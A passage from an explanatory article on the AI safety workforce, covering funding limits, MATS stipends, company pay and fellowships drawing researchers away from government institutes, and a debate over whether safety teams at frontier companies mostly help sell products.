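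Lack of money still limits some organisations. Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic funding, so an organisation it won't support has few alternatives. Training costs little compared with the money AI companies raise. Three MATS cohorts of 120 fellows would cost about $15 million a year, roughly 0.02% of what Anthropic raised in November.

For individuals, insecure income is often as much of a problem as low pay. Summer fellows at MATS receive $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend, but the survey only covered people who could afford to attend. One alum had been applying for safety jobs for years, had found living on short-term grants too stressful, and was starting to doubt that it was worth continuing.

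Companies can offer far more. Kidd mentions Google's pay and prestige as reasons it attracts so many applicants, and shares are an even stronger draw than salaries. An Anthropic employee with a large shareholding may have gained more in the ten weeks before the flotation than a charity or a government institute would pay her in years. Coxon left before his shares vested, but few people will do the same.

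Company fellowships also lead to company jobs. More than 40% of the first cohort of Anthropic's safety fellows went on to work there full time. Higher pay at companies brings some people into safety work who would otherwise build products. It can also move an experienced researcher from a government institute to a company, which leaves the institute with one fewer supervisor without adding to the number of safety workers. Because each supervisor makes room for several junior researchers, government institutes may lose more capacity than the number of departures alone would indicate.

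### Can more safety staff do harm?

Some people who take the danger very seriously reject the assumption made so far that another safety worker is a good thing, at least when the employer is a frontier company. Their reasons overlap with the case for leaving that followed Bengio's call. They argue that a safety team can reassure regulators and recruits and make a company's products easier to sell. They add that if capabilities work moves too fast for the safety team to keep up, the team's role becomes almost ceremonial.

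One critic applied this argument to the job board run by 80,000 Hours, which recommended jobs at AI companies as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. The listings under AI safety included an IT support job at OpenAI and a product manager job at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours took down one listing that looked more like capabilities work than it had at first, and left most of the others up. The critic would rather companies said openly that they were racing ahead than hired people for show.

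Another forum user replied that even a ceremonial job is useful because someone inside the company knows what the company is doing, capabilities researchers are more likely to take the danger seriously if they have lunch with a worried colleague every day, and only an employee can blow the whistle. The critic accepted the point about whistleblowing, provided that people actually did it, and asked when they would start resisting if not now.

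The resignations and the petition of 2026 partly answer that question, though the critic could fairly reply that speaking up hadn't slowed the companies down by September.

The argument also applies to only part of the field, because even by Olson's count most AI safety workers are outside the largest companies. It is a much weaker objection to hiring testers at a government institute, though published research can make products more attractive wherever its author works.

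Few graduates seem to go straight into capabilities work, though Mowshowitz thinks people who go into AI to help usually end up doing it. A quick check of more than 600 fellows and alumni from nine programmes found about 4.5% working at frontier companies outside the safety teams, a rough figure based partly on the researcher's judgement. In the 2024 MATS survey and its late replies, three alumni said they worked on capabilities. Two were in pretraining at Anthropic, the same kind of work Coxon did, and one of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to make AI safer.

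The critics are at least as worried about graduates who stay in safety, so a low percentage going into capabilities doesn't settle the matter. If 95 of 100 graduates join safety teams and mostly make chatbots easier to sell, they could speed up the race more than the five who went into capabilities. If one of the 95 persuades a company to hold back a dangerous model, that could outweigh everything the other 99 did. Programmes count where their graduates work, which wouldn't reveal either outcome.
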